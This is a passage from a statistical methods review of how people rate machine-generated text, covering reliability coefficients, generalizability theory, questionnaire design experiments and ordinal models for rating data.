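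Which of Uehara's two figures matters depends on whether the researcher uses single ratings or averages. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that many studies average several ratings but report only the reliability of a single one, which understates the reliability of their data. Shrout and Fleiss describe the opposite mistake in a study of interpersonal warmth. The average of 30 observers had a reliability of 0.90, but the researcher drew conclusions about single observers, whose unreported reliability was below 0.30. Shrout and Fleiss recommend reporting both figures in such cases.

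### Generalizability theory

The intraclass correlation accounts for error from raters, and Cronbach's alpha, in its usual form, accounts for error from items. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, accounts for both. The researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish, in this case the texts, and then treats the raters and items as samples from larger sets whose other members would have served equally well.

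If every rater answers every item about every text, the variance of a single answer has seven parts:

| Part | What it means | Error when ranking texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Some texts are better than others | No, this is the signal |
| Rater | One rater marks everything lower | No |
| Item | "Well-written" gets lower marks than "clear" | No |
| Text by rater | One rater dislikes a text that others like | Yes |
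| Text by item | One text is clear but badly written | Yes |
| Rater by item | One rater is strict only about "coherent" | No |
| Leftover | Slips and everything else | Yes |

The effects in the rows marked "no" shift all texts' scores equally, so they don't change the order. They count as error if the researcher cares about the scores themselves or if different texts have different raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the method, calls the two totals relative and absolute error variance.

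Averaging reduces each part in proportion to the number of raters or items that it depends on. For nr raters who each answer ni items, the reliability of a text's score, for ranking, is

Vt / (Vt + Vtr/nr + Vti/ni + Vleft/(nr × ni)),

where Vtr is the text-by-rater variance, Vti the text-by-item variance and Vleft the leftover variance.

Suppose the text variance is 1, the text-by-rater variance is 1.5, the leftover variance per item is 0.5, and all other variance components are zero. One rater answers four fluency items about each text. All four answers reflect the text's quality and the rater's personal reaction to it, which together have a variance of 2.5. Averaging over the four items reduces the leftover variance to 0.125, so Cronbach's alpha is 2.5/2.625, or about 0.95.

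The reliability of the text's score is only 1/2.625 = 0.38, because all four items pick up the rater's personal reaction, and another rater would have had a different one. Adding items can't fix this, since even with an unlimited number, one rater's score would have a reliability of 1/2.5 = 0.40.

If the same four answers come from four raters who each answer one item, the text-by-rater variance falls from 1.5 to 0.375, and the reliability rises to 1/1.5 = 0.67.

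| Raters per text | Items per rater | Answers per text | Reliability of the text's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.83 |

Six raters with one item each are as reliable as five raters with four items each, and they give 6 answers per text instead of 20. But raters also have to read the text, so the four-item design can take less time when the text is long. Suppose each answer takes five seconds. If a long summary takes two minutes to read, five raters with four items need 700 seconds per text, and six raters with one item need 750. If a sentence about a pub takes ten seconds to read, five raters with four items need 150 seconds. In the same time, ten raters could answer one item each, with a reliability of 0.83.

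Calculations like these are called decision studies. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports decision studies for student essays. The coefficient was 0.81 with two human raters and two writing tasks. With one rater, the researchers needed at least four prompts for each type of task to reach their target.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) breaks down the variance in ratings of emojis that language models produced for 290 sentences. Of the variance from random sources, consistent differences between raters made up 29.1%, their reactions to particular sentences 22.9%, the sentences 7.3% and unexplained noise 32.6%. The choice of language model, which the benchmark is meant to measure, accounted for 0.7% of the total variation. With three raters, the coefficient for the models' average scores was 0.336, and reaching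 0.80 would take 27 raters. Claude-3-Haiku ranked first when one of the three raters was removed and last when another was.

### Reliability of a program's average score

In that study, as in most comparisons of text generators, the object of measurement was the model, not the single output. Differences between texts are then part of the error, since a model might look good because it happened to get easy inputs. Suppose the budget covers 100 judgements of each model, with four items per judgement, and the variances are those from the worked example. If 20 texts get five raters each, the error variance of the model's average is 1/20 + 1.625/100 = 0.066. If 100 texts get one rater each, it is 2.625/100 = 0.026.

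*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation, recommends using one rater per text and rating as many different texts as the budget allows. It also recommends giving all the programs' outputs for the same input to the same rater, so that a strict rater is strict with every program.

Agreement can't be measured if every text has only one rating. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that separating rater differences from text differences requires at least two raters to judge the same text, and they recommend at least three for an accurate estimate. A sensible compromise is to collect several ratings for a small subset of the texts and one rating for the rest.

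*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) warns that raters can differ systematically in which programs they prefer. If one rater likes short summaries and a program always writes short ones, that rater will favour it on every text. Rating more texts doesn't reduce this error, which can only be averaged out by adding raters.

### Raters who judge many texts

The worked example had no differences in severity. Suppose now that severity has a variance of 0.5, that each rater judges 60 texts on four items, and that every text gets five raters drawn at random. The same ratings now have at least three reliabilities:

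| Score | What it is meant to measure | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's average over four items | That rater's own view of the text | 0.96 |
| A text's average over five raters | The quality of the text | 0.70 |
| A rater's average over 60 texts | The rater's severity | 0.92 |

The usual procedure puts every judgement in its own row and computes Cronbach's alpha over the four items, which gives the 0.96. This pools the judgements as if each came from a different person about a different text. Disagreement between raters in how severely they scored slightly raised alpha, which readers take as a sign of quality, from 0.95 to 0.96, but lowered the reliability of the texts' scores from 0.75 to 0.70.

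Averaging the five judgements of each text before computing Cronbach's alpha doesn't solve the problem, because the average still contains a fifth of the raters' severity and personal reactions, and all four items share it. Alpha would be 0.98 in this example.

Pooling can also mix relationships that point in opposite directions. Suppose that programs that invent more also omit less, so that across texts the items "factual" and "complete" each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5. Generous raters give high marks on both items, which adds 2 to each variance and to the covariance. Each item also has a leftover variance of 0.5. The pooled variances are then 3.5 and the covariance is 1.5, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60. The items are negatively correlated across texts, so their sum hides most of what they measure, yet this alpha looks like that of a mediocre scale whose items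 roughly belong together.

Multilevel reliability avoids the mixture by estimating variances and covariances separately for texts, raters and the residual, then computing a coefficient at the relevant level. In the example with "factual" and "complete", Cronbach's alpha for the texts' true scores is −2, a clear sign of a problem. Estimating the levels separately requires several raters per text and several texts per rater. Van der Lee and colleagues had both, so they could estimate how much of the variation in fluency comes from the texts.

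A pooled table also exaggerates how much evidence there is. The 11,400 rows in that study came from 193 people, and rows from the same person resemble each other. A confidence interval that treats the rows as independent will be too narrow.

### Ratings near the top of the scale

Chance-corrected coefficients can be low even when raters nearly always give the same mark. Suppose two raters judge 100 grammatical texts and use only 6 and 7. Both give 7 to 90 of the texts. On five of the other ten, the first rater gives 7 and the second gives 6, and on the remaining five the marks are reversed. The raters agree on 90% of the texts, but each gives 7 to 95% of them, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and kappa is −0.05. If they had instead agreed on 45 sevens and 45 sixes, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

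James calls this the kappa paradox and mentions two alternatives by the statistician Kilem Gwet, AC1 and AC2, which estimate chance agreement differently and are more stable when most ratings fall in one category. For the 100 grammatical texts, AC1 is about 0.9.

The low kappa is still defensible. Whenever one rater gave a 6, the other gave a 7, so the ratings contain no information about which texts are worse. Kappa is the better coefficient if the researcher wants to tell the texts apart, while AC1 is better for checking whether two raters will usually give the same mark. Reporting the percentage agreement and the distribution of the ratings alongside either coefficient would let readers see why it is high or low.

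The intraclass correlation also falls when the texts differ less, because the variance between texts is its numerator. If the text variance in the worked example drops from 1 to 0.2 and everything else stays the same, the reliability of one rater's four-item score falls from 0.38 to 0.11. Cronbach's alpha over the items falls only from 0.95 to 0.93, because the raters' personal reactions still make the items vary together. As programs improve and their texts become more alike, Cronbach's alpha can therefore stay high long after the ratings have stopped distinguishing the texts.

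### Is low agreement a fault?

Amidei, Piwek and Willis think that much of the disagreement between raters is legitimate, whereas most researchers treat it as a sign of careless raters or vague instructions. In *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), they wrote instructions for judging questions about a passage of text and revised them over three rounds of test ratings. Seven people then rated ten questions in a final round. Agreement stayed below 0.67 on every criterion, with a low of 0.11.

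They traced the disagreements to five causes. Some came from taste, as when a British rater disliked "in what city" and wanted "which". Others came from background knowledge, since the scrambled question "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?" made sense only to raters who knew the television series *Doctor Who*. Raters also made different assumptions, paid different amounts of attention to detail, and drew different inferences, such as whether a book was published in the city where it was printed.

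Amidei and colleagues conclude that instructions strict enough to remove all disagreement between raters would reward programs for writing unlike people. They propose setting an expected range of agreement for each task. Agreement below the range would mean that the ratings are too unreliable to use, and agreement above it might mean that the task was too constrained to be interesting. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* takes a similar view of language tasks in general, arguing that more than one answer is often correct and that disagreement can come from the rater, the data or the context.

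*Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) proposed reporting a correlation alongside the agreement coefficient. In its main example, three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4 for correctness. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.52, which is too low under Krippendorff's rule. But when the experts disagreed, the third tended to rate higher than the second, and the second higher than the first. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which measures whether raters put texts in the same order, was 0.98.

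Krippendorff objected to using correlations to measure agreement. A correlation measures how well one rater's marks can be predicted from another's by a straight line, Y = a + bX, whereas agreement requires Y = X. Amidei and colleagues quote this objection and reply that, for qualities such as fluency, asking for identical marks is unrealistic and relative consistency matters more.

They have a good point about severity. C and D rank the texts almost identically, and a kappa of 0.03 is a poor description of them. But the consistency form of the intraclass correlation already forgives severity, and gamma forgives much more. It is

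gamma = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (sum of the two),

so it leaves out every pair of texts that either rater scored equally. For C and D it is a perfect 1.00. With yes-or-no answers it reaches 1 too easily. Suppose one judge calls nine of ten questions fluent and another calls only three of those nine fluent. They disagree on six questions out of ten, and gamma is 1. Amidei and colleagues found a perfect gamma for three native speakers who rated the fluency of ten questions on a yes-or-no item, while kappa was below 0.4. That is weak evidence that the three shared an idea of fluency.

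Not all five causes of disagreement are matters of legitimate taste. In one case, raters wrongly accepted a question about the "Palace of Four Windows" because they hadn't noticed that the passage called it the Palace of the Four Winds. For correctness items, where raters can check a text against its data, low agreement usually means that someone missed something or that the instructions don't cover the case.

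Even for fluency, legitimate disagreement makes scores less certain. In the worked example, the text-by-rater variance of 1.5 could consist entirely of reasonable differences in taste. The reliability of one rater's score would still be 0.38, because a new group of raters would have different tastes and produce a different average. The correlation between two raters' single-item marks would also be low, at 1/3. Low agreement may therefore be nobody's fault, but the remedy is still to recruit more raters.

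High agreement can also be suspect, since James notes that oversimplified or biased instructions can produce it. Amidei and colleagues describe an earlier project in which three raters discussed their opinions between rounds and reached an agreement of 0.94 on one criterion, but doubt that another group would have settled on the same interpretation. Agreement reached through discussion may therefore not extend to other readers.

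A researcher can test whether a rater's unusual mark reflects taste or carelessness by asking the same person to rate the same text again some weeks later. The mark should stay roughly the same if it reflects taste and change if it reflects carelessness. Amidei and colleagues recommend paying more attention to this kind of consistency, and ten Hove and colleagues note that repeated ratings also make it possible to separate the text-by-rater variance from random error.

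## Experiments on the number of items and the form of the question

In the previous section's worked example, going from one fluency item to four raised the reliability of one rater's score for a text only from 0.33 to 0.38. Marketing researchers have argued for years about whether extra items add so little in real questionnaires. Academics in the field tend to measure an attitude with several items, while companies often ask a single question because longer surveys cost more and fewer people finish them.

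### One item or several

Bergkvist and Rossiter (2007), in *The predictive validity of multiple-item versus single-item measures of the same constructs*, had 92 business students rate magazine advertisements for a painkiller, a coffee, a pension plan and a pair of jeans. The students rated each advertisement on three seven-point items, such as good/bad, and the brand on three similar items. If three items measure the attitude to an advertisement better than one, they should also predict the attitude to the brand better. For the four products, the three-item advertisement score correlated with the brand score at 0.80, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.65. The correlations for the advertisement's good/bad item alone were 0.78, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.66.

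Bergkvist and Rossiter concluded that one good item is enough for a "doubly concrete" construct, where people easily and uniformly imagine both the thing they are rating and the quality they are rating it on. They excluded constructs with several parts, such as service quality, which need an item for each part. By this test, one item would probably be enough to rate whether a sentence on the screen is clear, but correctness would need several because it covers omissions, additions and mistakes.

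They also relied on a calculation by Drolet and Morrison. If the errors on different items correlate at 0.60, two items carry as much information as 1.25 independent ones, and an unlimited number carry as much as 1.67. In the worked example the errors correlate at 0.75, so even an unlimited number of fluency items from one rater would carry only as much information as 1.33 independent ones.

Long lists can also hide bad items. Drolet and Morrison put "unfamiliar/familiar", which does not measure liking, into a set of items about an advertisement. As the set grew from two items to ten, the gap between people's answers to the first item and to "unfamiliar/familiar" shrank by about 38%. A high Cronbach's alpha would make the bad item appear to belong in the set.

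Diamantopoulos, Sarstedt and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines for choosing between multi-item and single-item scales for construct measurement*, repeated the advertising test with 520 students and got a different result. Their five-item scale correlated with brand attitude at 0.81 or 0.82 for every product, while the single items' correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.79. Only the like/dislike item for the pain reliever predicted brand attitude about as well as the scale. The same item did clearly worse than the scale for coffee, at 0.73 compared with 0.82.

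Diamantopoulos and colleagues' larger sample partly explains why their results differed from those of Bergkvist and Rossiter, who had usable answers from only 55 to 86 students per product. Bergkvist and Rossiter also used a significance test meant for correlations from separate groups of people, although the same students had answered both versions. Diamantopoulos and colleagues used a test that allows for this.

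A simulation of 181,758 datasets varied the sample size, the number of items, the correlations between items and how strongly the items were related to the outcome. The multi-item scale predicted significantly better in 59.9% of the datasets and the single item in 14.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. These percentages depend on the mix of conditions in the simulation, so they do not show how often a scale predicts better in practice. When the chosen item was related to the outcome as strongly as the others, the scale did better 66% of the time and the single item practically never. To do better, the single item had to be more strongly related to the outcome than the others, and researchers rarely know in advance which item that will be.

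Diamantopoulos and colleagues consider a single item reasonable when there are fewer than 50 respondents, when the expected effects are weak, or when the items are nearly synonymous and correlate above 0.80 or have a Cronbach's alpha above 0.90. The sample-size condition is poor advice for someone choosing a measure, because a scale is no less accurate in a small study. There are just too few respondents to detect its advantage.

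The third rule makes more sense, and van der Lee and colleagues' overlapping fluency items satisfy it. Their correctness items also pass the Cronbach's alpha threshold, but dropping two of them would leave some kinds of fault unmeasured.

Later work has not settled the dispute. In a 2015 reply, *Measure Twice and Cut Once*, Kamakura pointed out that Bergkvist and Rossiter had measured both attitudes at the same time in the same survey, so a good mood or a habit of ticking the same box could raise the correlation whatever the number of items. Kamakura also found that single items predicted the milk consumption of a panel of shoppers less well than multiple items did. Bergkvist answered that Kamakura had not defined the attitudes and that one of them was perhaps not concrete.

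Ang and Eisend (2018), in *Single versus Multiple Measurement of Attitudes*, compared the effects of techniques such as humour in 189 advertising studies, some of which measured attitudes with one item and some with several. Only one of their 22 tests showed a significant difference, and they concluded that one item is enough.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Replacing a scale with a reliability of 0.90 with an item with a reliability of 0.70 shrinks a correlation by about 12%, for example from 0.17 to 0.15. In one of Ang and Eisend's comparisons, the average effect was 0.24 in the single-item studies and 0.06 in the others. Even that difference was not significant, so tests this insensitive could not detect a loss of 0.02.

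These studies all measured consumers' attitudes, and none used generated text. For generated text, the natural test would be whether one item ranks the programs in the same order as the full scale and matches a count of errors equally well. Anyone with access to the 11,400 judgements that Van der Lee and colleagues collected could run the first comparison without recruiting new raters.

### Criteria rated together or apart

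Text evaluators have experimented more with how to ask the question. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, took 100 texts from each of three programs that had competed in a challenge to turn data into sentences. Three crowd workers rated each text for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. In one setup, a worker saw the data and rated all three criteria in one task. In the other, each criterion was a separate task, and workers who rated naturalness did not see the data.

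The researchers tried three forms of question in both arrangements. The first was a six-point item. The second was magnitude estimation, in which the worker scores a text relative to a reference text with a fixed score. If the reference has 100, a text that seems twice as good gets 200. The third, which they named RankME, applies magnitude estimation to all the programs' texts for one input together, so that the scores also rank the programs.

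| Form of question | Naturalness and quality, rated together | Rated apart | Informativeness and quality, rated together | Rated apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point item | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

On the six-point items, naturalness and quality had a rank correlation of 0.54 when workers rated them together, but different workers hardly agreed on either. The intraclass correlations were 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality. Real differences between the texts would have produced more agreement, so most of the 0.54 probably came from a halo effect, in which each worker's own reaction to a text affected both answers.

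The correlation disappeared when workers rated the criteria in separate tasks, but the researchers had also hidden the data for some ratings, so either change could be responsible. Novikova and colleagues suggest that informativeness and quality still correlated because workers saw the data for both. Testing separate tasks with the data always visible would have distinguished the two explanations.

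The second arrangement also exposed a problem with "overall quality". Workers were supposed to consider grammar and fluency as well as content, but their answers were unrelated to other workers' ratings of naturalness. Workers who could see the data seem to have judged quality almost entirely by whether the text included the information.

The form of the question affected agreement most for naturalness, the vaguest criterion. When workers rated each criterion separately, the intraclass correlation for naturalness was 0.12 with the six-point item, 0.27 with magnitude estimation and 0.42 with RankME. The corresponding values for quality were 0.41, 0.60 and 0.68. For informativeness, which workers could check against the data, the correlation rose only from 0.78 with the six-point item to 0.82 with RankME. A better form of question seems to help most when raters have nothing to check a text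 against.

RankME was also the only method that separated all three programs on quality. On informativeness, however, plain magnitude estimation separated all three, while RankME left two tied. A method that finds more differences is not necessarily more accurate, and nobody knew the true order of these programs.

The organisers of the competition then used RankME on all 20 entries and a baseline program. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports 4,239 rankings for naturalness and 2,979 for quality, each comparing five texts. Different programs won on the two criteria. Programs that filled in templates came last for naturalness, but no type of program dominated on quality. Even with this many rankings, the organisers could not reliably tell apart the 13 programs in the second-best group for naturalness or the 11 in the second-best group for quality.

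### Rating or ranking

In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert compared ratings with rankings. They used 100 news articles, each with four summaries by programs and one by a person. They ran two studies for each of two qualities, coherence and repetition. In one, 60 people rated the summaries on a seven-point item, and in the other, people ranked the five summaries of each article from best to worst. Each person judged the 25 summaries of five articles, and three people judged every summary, which gave 1,500 judgements per study.

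The researchers measured reliability in two ways. Krippendorff's alpha measures whether raters agree about single summaries. Split-half reliability measures whether two separate groups of raters, reading different articles, would give the programs similar average scores. To calculate it, they split the data at random into two halves with no raters or articles in common, correlated the programs' scores in the two halves, and averaged the correlations over 1,000 splits.

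Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, ran a similar comparison on whether summaries are faithful to their articles. They used best-worst scaling, in which a rater reads several texts and picks only the best and the worst. With four texts, these two choices determine the order within five of the six pairs, all except the middle two. In a modified version, the rater also marks on a three-point scale how far apart the best and worst are. Four programs summarised 100 articles from each of two collections. Summaries in the first, from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, usually have three sentences, and those in the second, XSum, have one.

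| What people judged | Form of question | Krippendorff's alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Seven-point item | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | Ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Seven-point item | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition | Ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Factual consistency, CNN/*Daily Mail* | Five-point item | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Factual consistency, CNN/*Daily Mail* | Ten-point item | 0.13 | 0.51 |
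| Factual consistency, CNN/*Daily Mail* | Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Factual consistency, CNN/*Daily Mail* | Best-worst with gap | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Factual consistency, XSum | Five-point item | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Factual consistency, XSum | Ten-point item | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Factual consistency, XSum | Best-worst | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Factual consistency, XSum | Best-worst with gap | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The first four rows come from Steen and Markert and the others from Tang and colleagues. Agreement on single summaries can be 0.22 while split-half reliability is 0.96 because each half averages about 150 judgements per program, so individual disagreements mostly cancel. But a split-half figure based on four or five programs can be high because one program is much better or worse than the rest. In the coherence study, the programs' averages ranged from 3.52 to 5.25, but the raters could not distinguish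 the human-written summaries, which averaged 4.33, from one program's, which averaged 4.17.

Ranking was better than rating for coherence and took raters less time. It was worse for repetition, because most summaries had no repetition and got a 7. Raters who had to rank five equally good summaries, with no ties allowed, could only guess. Steen and Markert conclude that rating may be the better choice when many texts are alike.

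Tang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. On the CNN/*Daily Mail* articles, raters gave most summaries a 4 or a 5, and the programs' average ratings on the five-point item differed by only 0.16. Split-half reliability on these articles was 0.46 with the five-point item and 0.88 with best-worst scaling. On XSum, where the averages differed by 0.64, the five-point item was slightly more reliable than best-worst scaling.

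The two results are compatible if the news summaries differed slightly but the five-point item was too coarse to capture the differences. Two summaries can both deserve a 5 even if one stretches a fact slightly, and a forced choice reveals that difference. When neither summary contains any repetition, they do not differ in repetition, so a forced choice adds noise. Allowing ties would avoid some of that noise, and *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that the organisers of the data-to-text competition did so.

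Tang and colleagues also report that raters disagreed on 88% of the CNN/*Daily Mail* summaries with the five-point item and 75% with best-worst scaling. This gap is weaker evidence for best-worst scaling than it seems, because most of it comes from the number of possible answers. Best-worst scaling allows only three for each summary (best, worst or neither), so three raters answering at random would disagree on about 84% of summaries, compared with 96% on a five-point item.

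They also repeated the ratings, as Amidei and colleagues recommend. A week after the first round, 43 workers redid 860 annotations, and their new ratings differed from their first ones by an average of 0.92 points. Two unrelated ratings spread evenly over five points would differ by 1.6 on average. Much of the apparent difference in taste between these raters was therefore instability in each rater's own judgments, at least for factual consistency, where taste should matter little.

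The number of raters can matter more than the form of the question. Steen and Markert simulated equally good programs and raters who differed in severity and in which programs they liked. A standard significance test should then find a false difference 5% of the time. When the same three raters judged all 100 articles, the rate was about 40%, because the test assumes that the judgements are independent, and so three people's preferences can show up as a difference between programs. With 60 raters, the rate was only about three percentage points too high. Researchers can correct for this by including the raters in the statistical model or by averaging each group's judgements before testing.

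### Who rates, and what they compare with

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, studied short stories, which raters cannot check against source data. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a Reddit user, and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write stories for the same prompts. Three raters judged each story on four five-point items: grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

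Separate groups of crowd workers first rated the human stories and the GPT-2 stories. Three English teachers then rated all the human stories and, a week later, all the GPT-2 stories, without knowing that a machine had written the second set. In another experiment, new crowd workers saw the human and GPT-2 stories for the same prompt side by side.

| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
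|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story each | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from three groups of workers who rated the same human stories on different days. The stories' average likability ranged from 3.37 to 3.73, and GPT-2's stories got 3.42 from a fourth group. So if different groups rate two programs on different days, the difference in scores may come from the raters.

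The workers apparently judged each story against the others they had seen. Most rated only one or two stories, whereas the teachers said they needed 10 to 20 before their ratings settled. When workers saw a human story next to GPT-2's, they gave GPT-2 much lower marks for coherence and relevance. Their grammar scores barely changed, at 3.83 and 3.82, so the new layout did not make them harsher on everything GPT-2 wrote. The teachers also found little difference in grammar.

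These results do not establish that researchers need expert raters, because the three teachers had professional training and also read both kinds of story. Karpinska and colleagues had no teachers who saw only GPT-2's stories, so they could not separate the two influences. The side-by-side result suggests that seeing both kinds accounts for a good part of the teachers' advantage. The teachers still found larger gaps than the workers did, 1.28 points against 0.79 for relevance, and that difference may come from skill or effort.

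Effort varied. On average, about 42% of the ratings in an experiment came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, and one worker took a median of 13 seconds to read up to 150 words and answer four questions. The teachers took about 70 seconds per human story and 87 per GPT-2 story. They spent longer on the GPT-2 stories because they kept trying to work out what the author had meant. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers and $187.50 with the teachers, so the saving was small.

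The teachers agreed with each other on individual stories only slightly more than the workers did. Their Krippendorff's alpha for coherence was 0.14 on the human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's. Two of the teachers met to discuss 60 of the ratings on which they had differed most. They first rated the stories again, and in about 20% of cases one of them changed their earlier rating. After discussion, they agreed on 80%. The teachers' average ratings still clearly separated the human stories from GPT-2's.

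### Texts with fewer visible faults

The programs in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and many of their faults were obvious even to a rater who skimmed. GPT-2's stories often wandered from the prompt, and the data-to-text programs dropped facts. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so studies of them will look more like the CNN/*Daily Mail* comparison, where the five-point item had a split-half reliability of 0.46, than like the coherence study with 0.96. Steen and Markert had already left fluency out of their experiments because recent summarisers wrote so fluently that raters would struggle to tell them apart.

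The findings about raters should hold for longer. Nothing suggests that better texts would stop people from rushing, letting one impression affect several answers, or judging a text against whatever they read before it. The benefit of side-by-side presentation is harder to generalize, because the human text in the story experiment was clearly better. In the GEM evaluation, raters scored the human-written texts as less fluent than the output of most programs, so a human text may no longer set a high standard.

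*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* recommends using one rater per text, but this advice is based on ratings by experts who knew the task well. The paper warns that it may apply less to raters without that experience.

Forced choices are the most promising form of question for texts that are nearly alike, but the repetition study shows that they can produce an arbitrary ranking. A researcher could check for this by altering one fact in a few of the summaries. If raters don't pick the altered summaries as the worst far more often than chance, their choices among the others deserve little trust.

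## Treating ratings as interval data

Most researchers average the ratings for each program and compare the averages. They usually use a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, or an analysis of variance, which does the same for several groups. Statisticians call these tests parametric because they assume that the data follow a distribution of a known shape. Averaging also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

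### The case for means and t-tests

The best-known defence of this practice comes from medical education research. In *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, Carifio and Perla (2008) blame much of the dispute on people who confuse a single item with a scale. They compare a scale to a molecule, which has properties its atoms lack, and argue that the sum of many ordinal answers can behave as interval data even if no single answer does.

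Researchers who treat ratings as interval data also rely on simulations by Glass and colleagues, who broke the assumptions of the F-test, the calculation behind analysis of variance. The test still nearly always gave correct results, except when the groups' variances were extremely unequal. Tests that use only the order of the ratings are less sensitive, so researchers who avoid means may miss small differences. They also have to give up methods such as regression and factor analysis.

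Carifio and Perla say that a scale should have at least eight reasonably related items and that researchers should analyse a single item only very rarely. People who cite them often omit this condition. The fluency scale from van der Lee and colleagues has four items and their correctness scale has three, while many studies of generated text use only one item.

In *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*, Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016) had crowd workers write restaurant descriptions from pictures or coded data, and had other workers rate them on single six-point items. They cited Carifio and Perla to justify using means and parametric tests, but Carifio and Perla's argument does not cover single items. They also quoted Norman's 2010 assurance that researchers could use these tests "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion".

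More recent work supports part of this case. In the simulations in *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, parametric tests had clear advantages over rank-based ones, though rating data needed samples about 25% larger than a continuous measurement would. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) argues that a scale's level of measurement and a test's assumptions are separate matters, and that researchers should examine the assumptions instead of following Stevens's list of permitted statistics.

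The simulations show that a t-test is good at detecting whether two sets of ratings have different averages. People who evaluate text generators want to know whether one program's texts are more fluent, and they can infer this from the averages only if a higher average rating always means higher fluency.

### The case against

Jamieson (2004), in *Likert Scales*, gives the traditional objection. Rating points stand for words, and the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half", even if a researcher has numbered them 3 and 4. Jamieson recommends reporting the median or the most common answer, along with the percentage of raters who chose each point, and using rank-based tests. Ratings also tend to cluster at one end of the scale or form two separate groups, and a mean describes neither pattern well.

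Jamieson's milder complaint is that researchers who assume equal steps between ratings usually do not mention the assumption, let alone defend it. This is harder to dispute. A researcher who claims interval data should be able to say what unit a score of 3 is measured in.

Some rank-based tests also assume that the steps between ratings are equal. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which researchers often use when the same people rate two systems, subtracts one rating from the other and then ranks the differences. It therefore treats a drop from 7 to 5 as equal to a drop from 4 to 2. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers on human-computer interaction and found that 154 of their 362 rank-based and other non-parametric tests assumed equal steps in this way.

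### The ordered probit model

A third option keeps more information than ranks without assuming equal steps. The ordered probit model starts from the same idea as ordinal alpha, that each rating reflects a hidden continuous impression cut into ranges. Seven points need six thresholds between the ranges. If the hidden impressions of a program's texts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

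P(rating = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ),

where τₖ is the threshold between points k and k + 1, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a rating of 1 the second term is 0, and for a rating of 7 the first term is 1.

Software estimates the thresholds from the ratings. Syiem and Velloso give a simple example in which 10% of the answers are 1 and 15% are 2. In a standard normal distribution, 10% of the values lie below −1.28, so that is the first threshold. Another 15% brings the total to 25%, which puts the second threshold at −0.67. If raters hesitate to give a 7, the top threshold will lie far above the one before it. Because the hidden scale has no natural unit, the researcher has to set its zero and its spread, for example by giving one program a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

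In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) extend the model to studies of generated text. They let μ depend on the program, the rater and the input, so a severe rater has a lower μ for every text. Rieser also co-wrote the 2016 paper that defended means on single items. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial for psychologists, with free software.

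The model assumes that a hidden quantity exists, that it is roughly normally distributed, and that the thresholds are the same for every program. The basic version also assumes the same σ for all programs. A researcher can relax the last two assumptions, but has to know to do so.

Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal models of this kind and demonstrate them on published data. In one study, 102 people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality, by doing it themselves or by watching one of three kinds of avatar. The original researchers used analyses of variance to compare the groups on nine measures of workload and found no differences. Using ordinal models, Syiem and Velloso found that people who watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand (p = 0.019) and more stress (p = 0.037) than those who did the task.

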